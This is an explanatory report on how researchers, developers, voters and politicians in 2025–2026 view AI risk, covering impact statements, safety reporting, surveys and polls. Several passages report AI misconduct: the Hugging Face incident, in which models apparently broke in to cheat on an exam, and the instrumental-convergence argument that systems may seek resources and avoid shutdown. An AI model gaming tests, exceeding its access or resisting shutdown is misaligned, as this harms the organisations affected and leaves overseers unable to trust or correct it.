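The rule surely explains part of the difference between two out of 100 and 45 out of 88. But people who write about attacks are already thinking about misuse, so the share was probably lower in other subfields. Ashurst and colleagues found "negative" or a synonym in 80% of all the statements, but they call this a crude proxy, and a word count doesn't distinguish a serious discussion from a passing mention.

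Many researchers could name a harm when asked, so their earlier silence had not meant that they were unaware of any. Three-quarters of theory papers included at least some discussion, even though the organisers had said that very theoretical work could skip it.

In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of researchers had spent less than two hours on their NeurIPS broader impact statements, and nearly half had spent less than one. They had little reason to do more, because NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely for a poor statement.

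A separate ethics review had more power. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers, a small number for NeurIPS, which accepted nearly 1,900 papers. The conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the researchers revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

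### From statement to checklist

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate section with a checklist, partly because researchers wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page, but researchers could use it for more results instead.

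The current checklist has a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative impacts. Researchers can answer yes, no or "N/A", and must explain either of the last two. Four papers from 2026 show some of the ways researchers use the checklist, but not how common each answer is.

- *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), on methods for predicting the time until an event such as a death, has "N/A", on the grounds that the analysis has no obvious or direct link to harm.
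- *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) has "No". The explanation is that the paper mentions a benefit, making it harder to fish for publishable results, but no negative effects.
- *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) has "N/A", with the concession that the method could speed up AI development and so "shares the many risks of advancing AI". The explanation adds that none of those risks is specific to this work.
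- *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) has "Yes". The researchers thought the impact of their own paper negligible, but they discussed the dangers of its wider field in the appendices.

The last two papers describe their own importance in much the same way but give different answers, so counting the answers would be a poor measure of concern. The third paper's reasoning is also fair for almost any single paper, since one technique rarely changes much. But progress in AI comes largely from such papers, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody discusses the risks of their combined progress.

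Since late 2022, the language-processing conferences ACL and EMNLP have required researchers to describe the limitations of their work. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,067 limitations sections from 2020 to 2025, fewer than 300 of which predate the requirement. The table compares these rules with those at two music conferences that Barnett and colleagues studied.

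| Rule | Papers | Share that wrote something | What they wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional ethics page, ISMIR 2024 | 133 | 28% | 22% of all papers discussed possible ethical implications |
| Required impact statement, NeurIPS 2020 | 1,898 | 90% | Benefits more than harms |
| Required ethics statement, NIME 2024 and 2025 | 50 that mention AI | 98% | Mostly funding, consent and sources of data |
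| Required limitations section, ACL and EMNLP since late 2022 | 15,944 | 99.4% | Weaknesses of the research, which need not involve harm |

When organisers require a statement, researchers reliably write one, and its content depends heavily on what the organisers ask for. NIME's organisers asked about funding, conflicts of interest and consent in their guidelines, and most researchers addressed only those topics. Organisers can therefore get researchers to write about harms by asking for them plainly. None of these studies followed researchers to see whether writing about harm affected what they worked on next.

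### What developers report about their models

Companies usually publish test results when they release a model. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field from Stanford University's institute HAI, compared the results developers reported for seven prominent models of 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers reported results on standard capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and programming, but few did so for benchmarks of what the report calls responsible AI, such as tests of social bias, truthfulness and resistance to misuse.

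The report lists nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks. For seven models, developers had published 36 of 63 possible capability results and five of 63 possible responsible-AI results. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5. Only GPT-5.2 had a score on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try to get around its safeguards.

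Companies do more safety testing than these figures suggest. Stanford HAI notes that they run internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests, but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Some harms are also hard to score on a common scale, because a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for one used in a hospital. The missing results are therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot compare models on safety, but weaker evidence that companies neglect safety.

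For some harms, though, companies may not be testing much. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers released with their models. They looked at seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. A report got 0 for no mention of a subject and 3 for a detailed evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside evaluations by searching for these subjects.

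Changes over time are more informative because they compare developers with their own past reporting. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Companies had reported these costs before, so difficulty alone cannot explain the drop.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from model developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that the company played down bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies kept quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. Offensive content got more attention, which interviewees linked to the damage it can do to a company's reputation.

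Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but the answers fit the incentive explanation well. Companies look hardest at harms that would drive away their customers, and less at harms to other people. The study didn't cover evaluations of biological weapons risk and similar dangers, so companies may have reported more on those while reporting less on bias.

### Counting incidents

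Reporting on responsible AI stayed sparse while records of harm grew. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The annual figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a second monitor, which gathers cases automatically from news in several languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026.

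Both counts depend on somebody reporting the harm. Editors at the AI Incident Database check each submission, but its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The other monitor covers more languages but still relies on the news. If journalists become more interested in AI, both totals can rise without any increase in harm. They can also rise because more people use AI, even if each use is as safe as before. Private harms, or harms in places with few reporters, may never be counted.

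A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey does not depend on journalists. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China and relied on companies to report their own incidents, but it suggests that the 55% rise in the incident database is a poor measure of how much more often AI went wrong inside businesses.

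Better benchmark reporting, such as publishing scores for social bias, would not have prevented many of these incidents. In 2025, for example, criminals set up fake websites for Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American craft retailer, and took shoppers' money and card details. Security experts said AI tools had made such sites much easier to produce.

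## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys only partly support the idea that researchers write little about harm because they think the risks are small. In the best-known survey, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of causing human extinction or something similarly permanent, and most respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. But few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry, and as a group they don't consider work on the underlying problem more valuable today than work on other problems in AI.

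### What three teams asked

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. The researchers asked about half of the respondents how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and 47% of answers were at least 10%. Some were much higher, which raised the mean to 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

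The other respondents got one of two variants. The median was again 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, but 10% when it covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The 10% figure should be no higher than the median for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, because losing control is just one of those ways. Respondents evidently did not have precise figures in mind.

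*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London, used an open question instead of asking for numerical estimates. The team emailed AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. It asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of answers, and the most common worry, malicious use, in 10.6%. In a separate question, 87% of researchers said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater.

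*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".

| | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 5–24 October 2023 | 20 June–22 July 2024 | Probably 2024 |
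| People invited | Authors at six AI venues | Authors of AI preprints | Mostly authors at NeurIPS |
| Responses | 2,778 | 4,260 | 111 |
| Response rate | 15% | 4.3% (7.6% counting everyone who started) | About 10% |
| Question | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | The one thing that worries you most | Whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Answer | Median of 5% (10% in one variant) | 3.4% named existential risk | 77% agreed |

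The 77% is the weakest of these results, because respondents could agree that researchers should be concerned without committing to anything. In the same survey, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

### A 5% chance and a different main worry

One person could easily give both the AI Impacts and UCL answers, even though the results seem to conflict. For example, a researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction, be nearly certain that criminals will use AI to defraud people this year, and expect AI to bring great advances in medicine. She would answer 5% when AI Impacts asked for a probability. If the UCL team asked for the one thing that worried her most, she would write "misuse" and add that the benefits outweigh the risks.

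Many AI researchers are hopeful about AI but also see serious risks. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, about a third of the whole sample, still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, by Luye Bao and two colleagues, in which the largest group of AI scientists (41% of 2,352) saw both high risks and high benefits.

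The UCL figure of 3.4% also looks less small beside the other answers. No single worry came up in as many as 11% of answers, and bias, a central subject of AI ethics research, came up in only 4.5%. Alignment and control came up in 4.0%, and people losing agency or meaning came up in 1.0%. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so these last two may overlap with each other and with the 3.4%. Between 4% and 8.4% of answers fell into at least one of those three categories.

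Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concluded that researchers worry mainly about how people use AI, but conceded in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because of the larger group concerned with control. Few of the people who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant, so the same one-word answer could have referred to an engineered virus or to students' essays. Grace and colleagues asked about specific dangers, and 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern. Only false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) scored higher.

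It is still odd to believe in a 5% chance of extinction and worry more about fraud, because on many ways of comparing harms, even a small chance of extinction would outweigh most certain harms. The researcher in the example may care less about distant dangers, think she can do nothing about this one, or have written 5% without firmly believing it. Most researchers don't dismiss the danger, judging by the AI Impacts question, which is better evidence on that point than the UCL question. The UCL question comes closer to measuring how readily the danger comes to mind.

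### Disputes over wording and samples

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that the wording of the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, reveals little about their uncertainty and leaves no room for them to describe risk in other terms. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

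This objection is partly fair, because asking for a number doesn't suit people who think nobody can give one. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050, some said that too little was known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low, and three mathematics professors put it at 60 to 80%. The complaint that probabilities hide disagreement is less convincing, because Grace and colleagues published the very wide spread of answers as well as the median.

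Other critics objected to the questions' assumptions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some asked people to assume machines would surpass humans at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

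The assumption about superhuman machines probably did little to inflate the result. The question about good and bad outcomes included it, but the three questions specifically about extinction did not, and the answers were similar. It is harder to answer Van Erven's point that respondents may have had very different events in mind, and that some may not have been thinking of literal extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that this is a real limitation.

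Her published objections to the UCL survey concern its sample rather than its wording. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for hers, and complains that the UCL team reported no attempt to check whether the people who replied differed from those who didn't. Her team had paid respondents, did not mention risk in the invitation and looked up the backgrounds of many people who did not reply. She also criticised the UCL team for leaving out a fifth of the completed surveys. The UCL team's later paper explains that the team kept only surveys whose respondents had ticked a consent form, but the paper still doesn't compare respondents with people who did not reply.

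The UCL wording is also a problem because the question allowed only one answer. The responses show what people put first, but not how likely or serious they think everything else is. O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% figure a "corrective" to the focus on long-term risks. It is good evidence against the claim that most AI researchers think mainly about extinction, but not against the claim that most consider extinction possible.

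Both surveys had funders with an interest in the subject. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the AI Impacts survey. The UCL survey was part of a project on public voices in AI under a British responsible-AI programme, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is the best evidence that the survey's result is not due to worried respondents.

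The 5% figure may not be a good estimate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. In another test by the same forecasting team, members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that her respondents meant a tiny probability when they wrote 5%, because they could have written 0 or 1, and because people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that 5% reflects what researchers believe, but they do not show that researchers are good forecasters.

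AI researchers can also appear less worried when a survey asks them a yes-or-no question. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which only 36% of 327 language-processing researchers agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

### Important, but not more valuable to work on today

Grace and colleagues came close to asking why so few researchers study AI risk if most don't dismiss it. They showed respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with a highly advanced AI system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who read it, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

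AI researchers' forecasts suggest one reason few of them study AI risk. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 24 years after the survey. Someone who expects to wait that long may reasonably leave the problem for later, especially if they share Yann LeCun's view that engineers need a design before they can make it safe. The problem's difficulty could also lead young researchers to put it off, since they need results within a few years.

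Even so, 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. This is good evidence that most researchers are not content with the present division of effort. It is weaker evidence that they are concerned about extinction, because the survey defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. Respondents could also favour more safety research and still expect other people to do it, particularly if their own jobs and grants depended on capabilities work.

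About 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers may therefore take the risk seriously in principle while distrusting the warnings they hear.

### Whether researchers know the arguments

Another possible explanation is that researchers have not come across the case for severe risk. Field tested this by asking how well people knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals.

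Suppose one system's goal is to schedule trains and another's is to design drugs. Both would do better with more computing power, and both would fail if somebody switched them off too early. If they were good enough at planning, both might therefore try to get more computers and avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct or any ill will towards people. Nick Bostrom popularized this argument in *Superintelligence*, and it is one of the main reasons for thinking that a system with a harmless goal could still be dangerous.

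Sixty-three percent of Field's respondents, and 70% of the academics among them, had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. A third of all respondents knew equally little about the alignment problem, a much more basic idea. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard" of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% was the share who knew it fairly well or very well.

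About two-fifths of the same people knew just as little about empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, which are standard topics in machine-learning courses. Machine learning is a large field, and researchers often don't know the terms used in other parts of it.

The people who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. Field asked about scalable oversight, which means ways for people to check the work of systems more capable than they are. Only about 25 people knew the term well. About four of them (15%) agreed that people could always switch off an AI system that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with thinking that people overstate the risks, and differences in familiarity accounted for about 5% of the differences in opinion.

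Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The data fit that explanation, but they would look the same if people who already worried about AI then read about AI safety and learned its terms. Safety researchers are the clearest case, and Field's sample included a few of them, most recruited through a fellowship in AI safety. They made up under a tenth of respondents, but the survey was so small that they could account for a good part of the correlation.

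The knowledge and the concern could also both come from expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Someone who expects AGI has more reason to read about its dangers and to fear them. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who thought AGI was inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

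In Field's survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew more about instrumental convergence than its name, so at least 14% accepted something like its conclusion while knowing at most its name.

A better test would be to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field included a short test of this kind, and opinions hardly moved. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median probability as everyone else, which also counts against a strong version of the unfamiliarity explanation. Unfamiliarity could still keep people from working on the subject, because a researcher who vaguely thinks there is a 5% chance of disaster, but has never read any safety research, will not know of a safety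 problem to work on.

### AI as normal technology

Some researchers know the arguments about AI risk well and reject them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the most developed version of this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity, which changed almost everything, but did so over decades and under human control.

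Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on the difference between inventing something and using it. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric power, because owners had to change the layout of their buildings and the way their employees worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI, too, to spread only as fast as people can adapt. Turning a better model into a reliable product takes time, and hospitals or banks that could suffer badly from mistakes adopt new products slowly. Society would then have time to learn from small failures before it relied on AI for anything that could cause a large one.

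They also distinguish capability from power. An AI system can do only as much damage as its access to money, machines and accounts allows, and companies have good commercial reasons to restrict a system they cannot trust. Engineers already know how to limit access, monitor behaviour and build in ways to stop a machine. Making the model safe is often the wrong aim, because harm depends on context. A model asked to write a persuasive email may be unable to distinguish a salesman from a fraudster. Email filters and trained staff can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message.

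If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, researchers who worry first about misuse have sensible priorities, and the small number of papers about catastrophe is no cause for alarm. They add that drastic measures against extreme risks could also do harm. Restricting advanced AI to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' defences. They prefer measures that would help under many forecasts, such as better security and early reporting of accidents.

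The most serious reply is that slow adoption elsewhere does not slow down the companies that build AI. Anthropic let Claude write most of its code without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. If AI systems speed up AI research, capabilities could advance a long way before the rest of the economy adjusts. An AI system can also affect organisations that never chose to use it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the company contained the break-in, as they would expect good ordinary security to do. One success against today's models is encouraging but limited evidence about more capable ones.

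Their position also requires more research than it might seem to. If safety depends on restricting and monitoring systems that may behave badly, someone has to find out whether the restrictions work, and hardly any of the papers in the conference counts were on that subject.

The hardest disagreement is about what to do without reliable probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk have no sound basis and should not guide policy. Their critics reply that the forecast of slow, controllable change is also uncertain. Someone who is 90% confident in it still has to decide how much to spend preparing for the other 10%, just as people buy fire insurance without knowing the exact odds of a fire.

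The survey answers do not fully support O'Donovan and colleagues' claim that researchers tend to see AI as normal technology. A person can worry about misuse because they think AI is becoming extraordinarily powerful. In the survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the team did not define AGI.

### Surveys since 2025

The three main surveys all predate the most capable AI agents. People who answered the AI Impacts survey in October 2023 were judging earlier models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said he had seen little sense in slowing development in 2023, because models could not yet work coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks. He now called the situation "totally different", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

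ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys. Between those surveys, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but the 2023 figures appear to be the latest it has published.

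Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations took no new precautions. With practical precautions, they still gave five risks more than a 10% chance, including weapons and cyberattacks, and unemployment and inequality.

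These figures are not comparable with the 5% for extinction, because Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. Many of the experts also work on AI risk or governance, so the panel is a poor guide to what capabilities researchers think.

Reports of such surveys can also misstate what an answer meant. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, asked the panelists to predict one another's views. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this figure as the probability of that scenario, then corrected it after a reader objected.

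In the most recent poll of researchers, held from 1 to 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and most saw the main dangers in how people would use it and in its effects on society. The AI Impacts survey had found a similar mix of views three years earlier.

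Their views on speed may have changed more. Nearly 40% wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on what is probably the same poll and put the share who favoured slowing or stopping at more than half. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% chose faster progress. The questions differed, and the newer poll had 103 respondents, so chance alone could move a result by about ten percentage points either way. A large survey using the 2023 wording would show whether opinion has shifted.

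## Opinion polls and news coverage

Every year since 2023, about half of Americans have told pollsters they are more concerned than excited about AI. Until autumn 2026, though, few treated it as an important political issue. Its importance to voters then rose very quickly, but it still came only 22nd of 39 issues in the ranking that recorded the rise.

### Concern since 2021

The most useful long-running figures come from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the answers for six years.

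| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT was spreading. The changes since then are too small to mean much, given the latest survey's margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Pew Research Center questioned 3,488 adults for that survey between 22 and 28 June 2026, too early to measure any reaction to that summer's incidents.

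Someone already worried about AI would give the same answer to Pew's question after becoming more worried. Fox News did find a rise when it asked voters how worried they were. Its *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63% of registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier.

Americans are unusually worried by international standards. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question in 2025. In South Korea, only 16% were more concerned than excited. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries Gallup surveyed, though worry was high in Western ones.

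In an Ipsos survey cited in the public opinion chapter of Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83% of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the true difference may be smaller.

### Where AI ranks among issues

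In July 2026, Pew Research Center asked American voters to say in their own words what they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about (*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, 2026). AI was not on the published list of topics, which ranged from economic subjects at 29% to the least common topics at 4% each.

Politicians' staff had noticed little demand either. Punchbowl News asked senior congressional aides to choose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). In April, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres, which house the computers AI runs on.

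AI was more prominent by early October. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote. It ranked 11th of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84% but just behind abortion at 46% and gun policy at 45%. The July result is not directly comparable, because voters answering that open question had to think of AI unprompted, while voters in the Pew poll could call many issues very important.

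An issue's rank also depends on what else is on the list. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports that AI regulation came directly after immigration and petrol prices in a September poll by Emerson College. AI regulation ranked much lower when the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked voters about priorities for the next Congress. About four in ten wanted new AI laws to be a high priority, compared with about eight in ten for lowering the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

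AI can matter to voters as part of another issue. The progressive polling group Data for Progress surveyed 447 swing voters in May and June. The New Republic's *Swing Voters Want Progressive Populism* reports that a ban on AI using personal data to set wages or prices was among the three proposals most likely to win them over to the Democrats. When the same voters chose the issue that mattered most to their vote, AI was not in the top three, and only 6% chose the third-ranked issue. The proposed ban appeals to people worried about the cost of living, whatever they think of AI.

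### Why worried people rank it low

Many people expect AI to do more harm to society than to themselves. In an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll from October 2026, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Sixty-five percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, but far fewer workers worry about losing their own. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% told Gallup they worried about technology making their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

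In October 2026, half of Americans were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). A larger share, 74%, were very concerned about petrol and energy prices, and everyone who drives pays for petrol. After months of war with Iran, that share was up from 43% in January.

Voters also had no obvious way to act on their worry. In July, Pew Research Center asked people which party they agreed with on twelve subjects. On AI, 51% said neither; the next highest figure was 33%, for the budget deficit. If neither party offers the AI policy voters want, they can't easily choose between the parties on that issue, however worried they are. AI's low ranking may therefore partly reflect what politicians were offering. If so, it could change quickly once they took sides.

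There are signs that Republicans and Democrats have begun to divide over AI. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By October there were clear gaps on other questions. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in another AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In Pew's October survey, 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans.

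### After the Hugging Face incident

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, gave journalists and politicians a real case of AI systems doing something harmful that nobody had told them to do. It was also easy to explain, because the models had in effect broken in to cheat on an exam.

Mowshowitz describes attention building slowly after the incident and reaching a tipping point in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Around then, the Democratic pollster David Shor reported that the salience of AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. When asked where AI now ranked, he put it 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

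In Shor's comparison, AI events over the whole previous year moved voters no more than that single week did, even though the year included the disclosure of the break-in and weeks of reporting on it. The break-in may still have prepared people to take a resignation seriously, but a machine's misconduct alone evidently did not make AI a leading concern for most voters.

CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most wanted development to slow down, but very few wanted it to stop, because most also hoped for medical discoveries and thought the United States had to stay ahead of China. AI researchers gave a similar mix of answers in separate surveys.

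Officials also acted. Mowshowitz lists a federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, a subpoena to OpenAI from California's attorney general, and a legal advocacy group's lawsuit over the break-in. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Its witnesses included the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour.

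Tenobrus, an online commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that senators of both parties already knew the details of the Hugging Face incident and used terms such as "misalignment" correctly. They worked out for themselves why it might be dangerous to let poorly understood models build their successors, and one asked whether Congress should make that illegal. The account comes from one enthusiastic viewer, and senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Even so, it describes a Congress that takes AI more seriously than it seemed to months earlier, when aides put AI near the bottom of voters' concerns.

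Some politicians had prepared before the public paid attention. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House of Representatives, had been persuaded by *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about extinction from AI. Soares told the magazine *Intelligencer* that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. After the resignation, he went to meet one representative, and at least five more dropped in, asking how much time was left and what they should do.

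### The November midterms

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Many of the winners had campaigned against technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports, for example, that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used unease about data centres to help defeat Republican incumbents. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026), drawing on reporting by *Politico*, counts 659 Democratic advertisements about data centres in this election cycle and none between 2020 and 2024.

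Residents of ten states voted directly on data centres, and in 44 of the 45 contests with complete counts they backed restrictions or rejected new developments, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. That number makes the movement look more widespread than it was, because 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points this out, and adds that some measures were outright bans while others only dealt with zoning or required approval for new buildings. Cato generally opposes regulation, but its Ohio figure is a simple count. Polls also show opposition to data centres. In the Pew Research Center's October survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported data centres near them, and 8% liked such leaders.

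None of this measures opinion on the risks of AI. People who use a chatbot every day can still object to a data centre because it is noisy, uses a lot of electricity and may raise their bills. Stopping a data centre would also do little to prevent a catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety notes that developers can build elsewhere or improve their models without more computing power.

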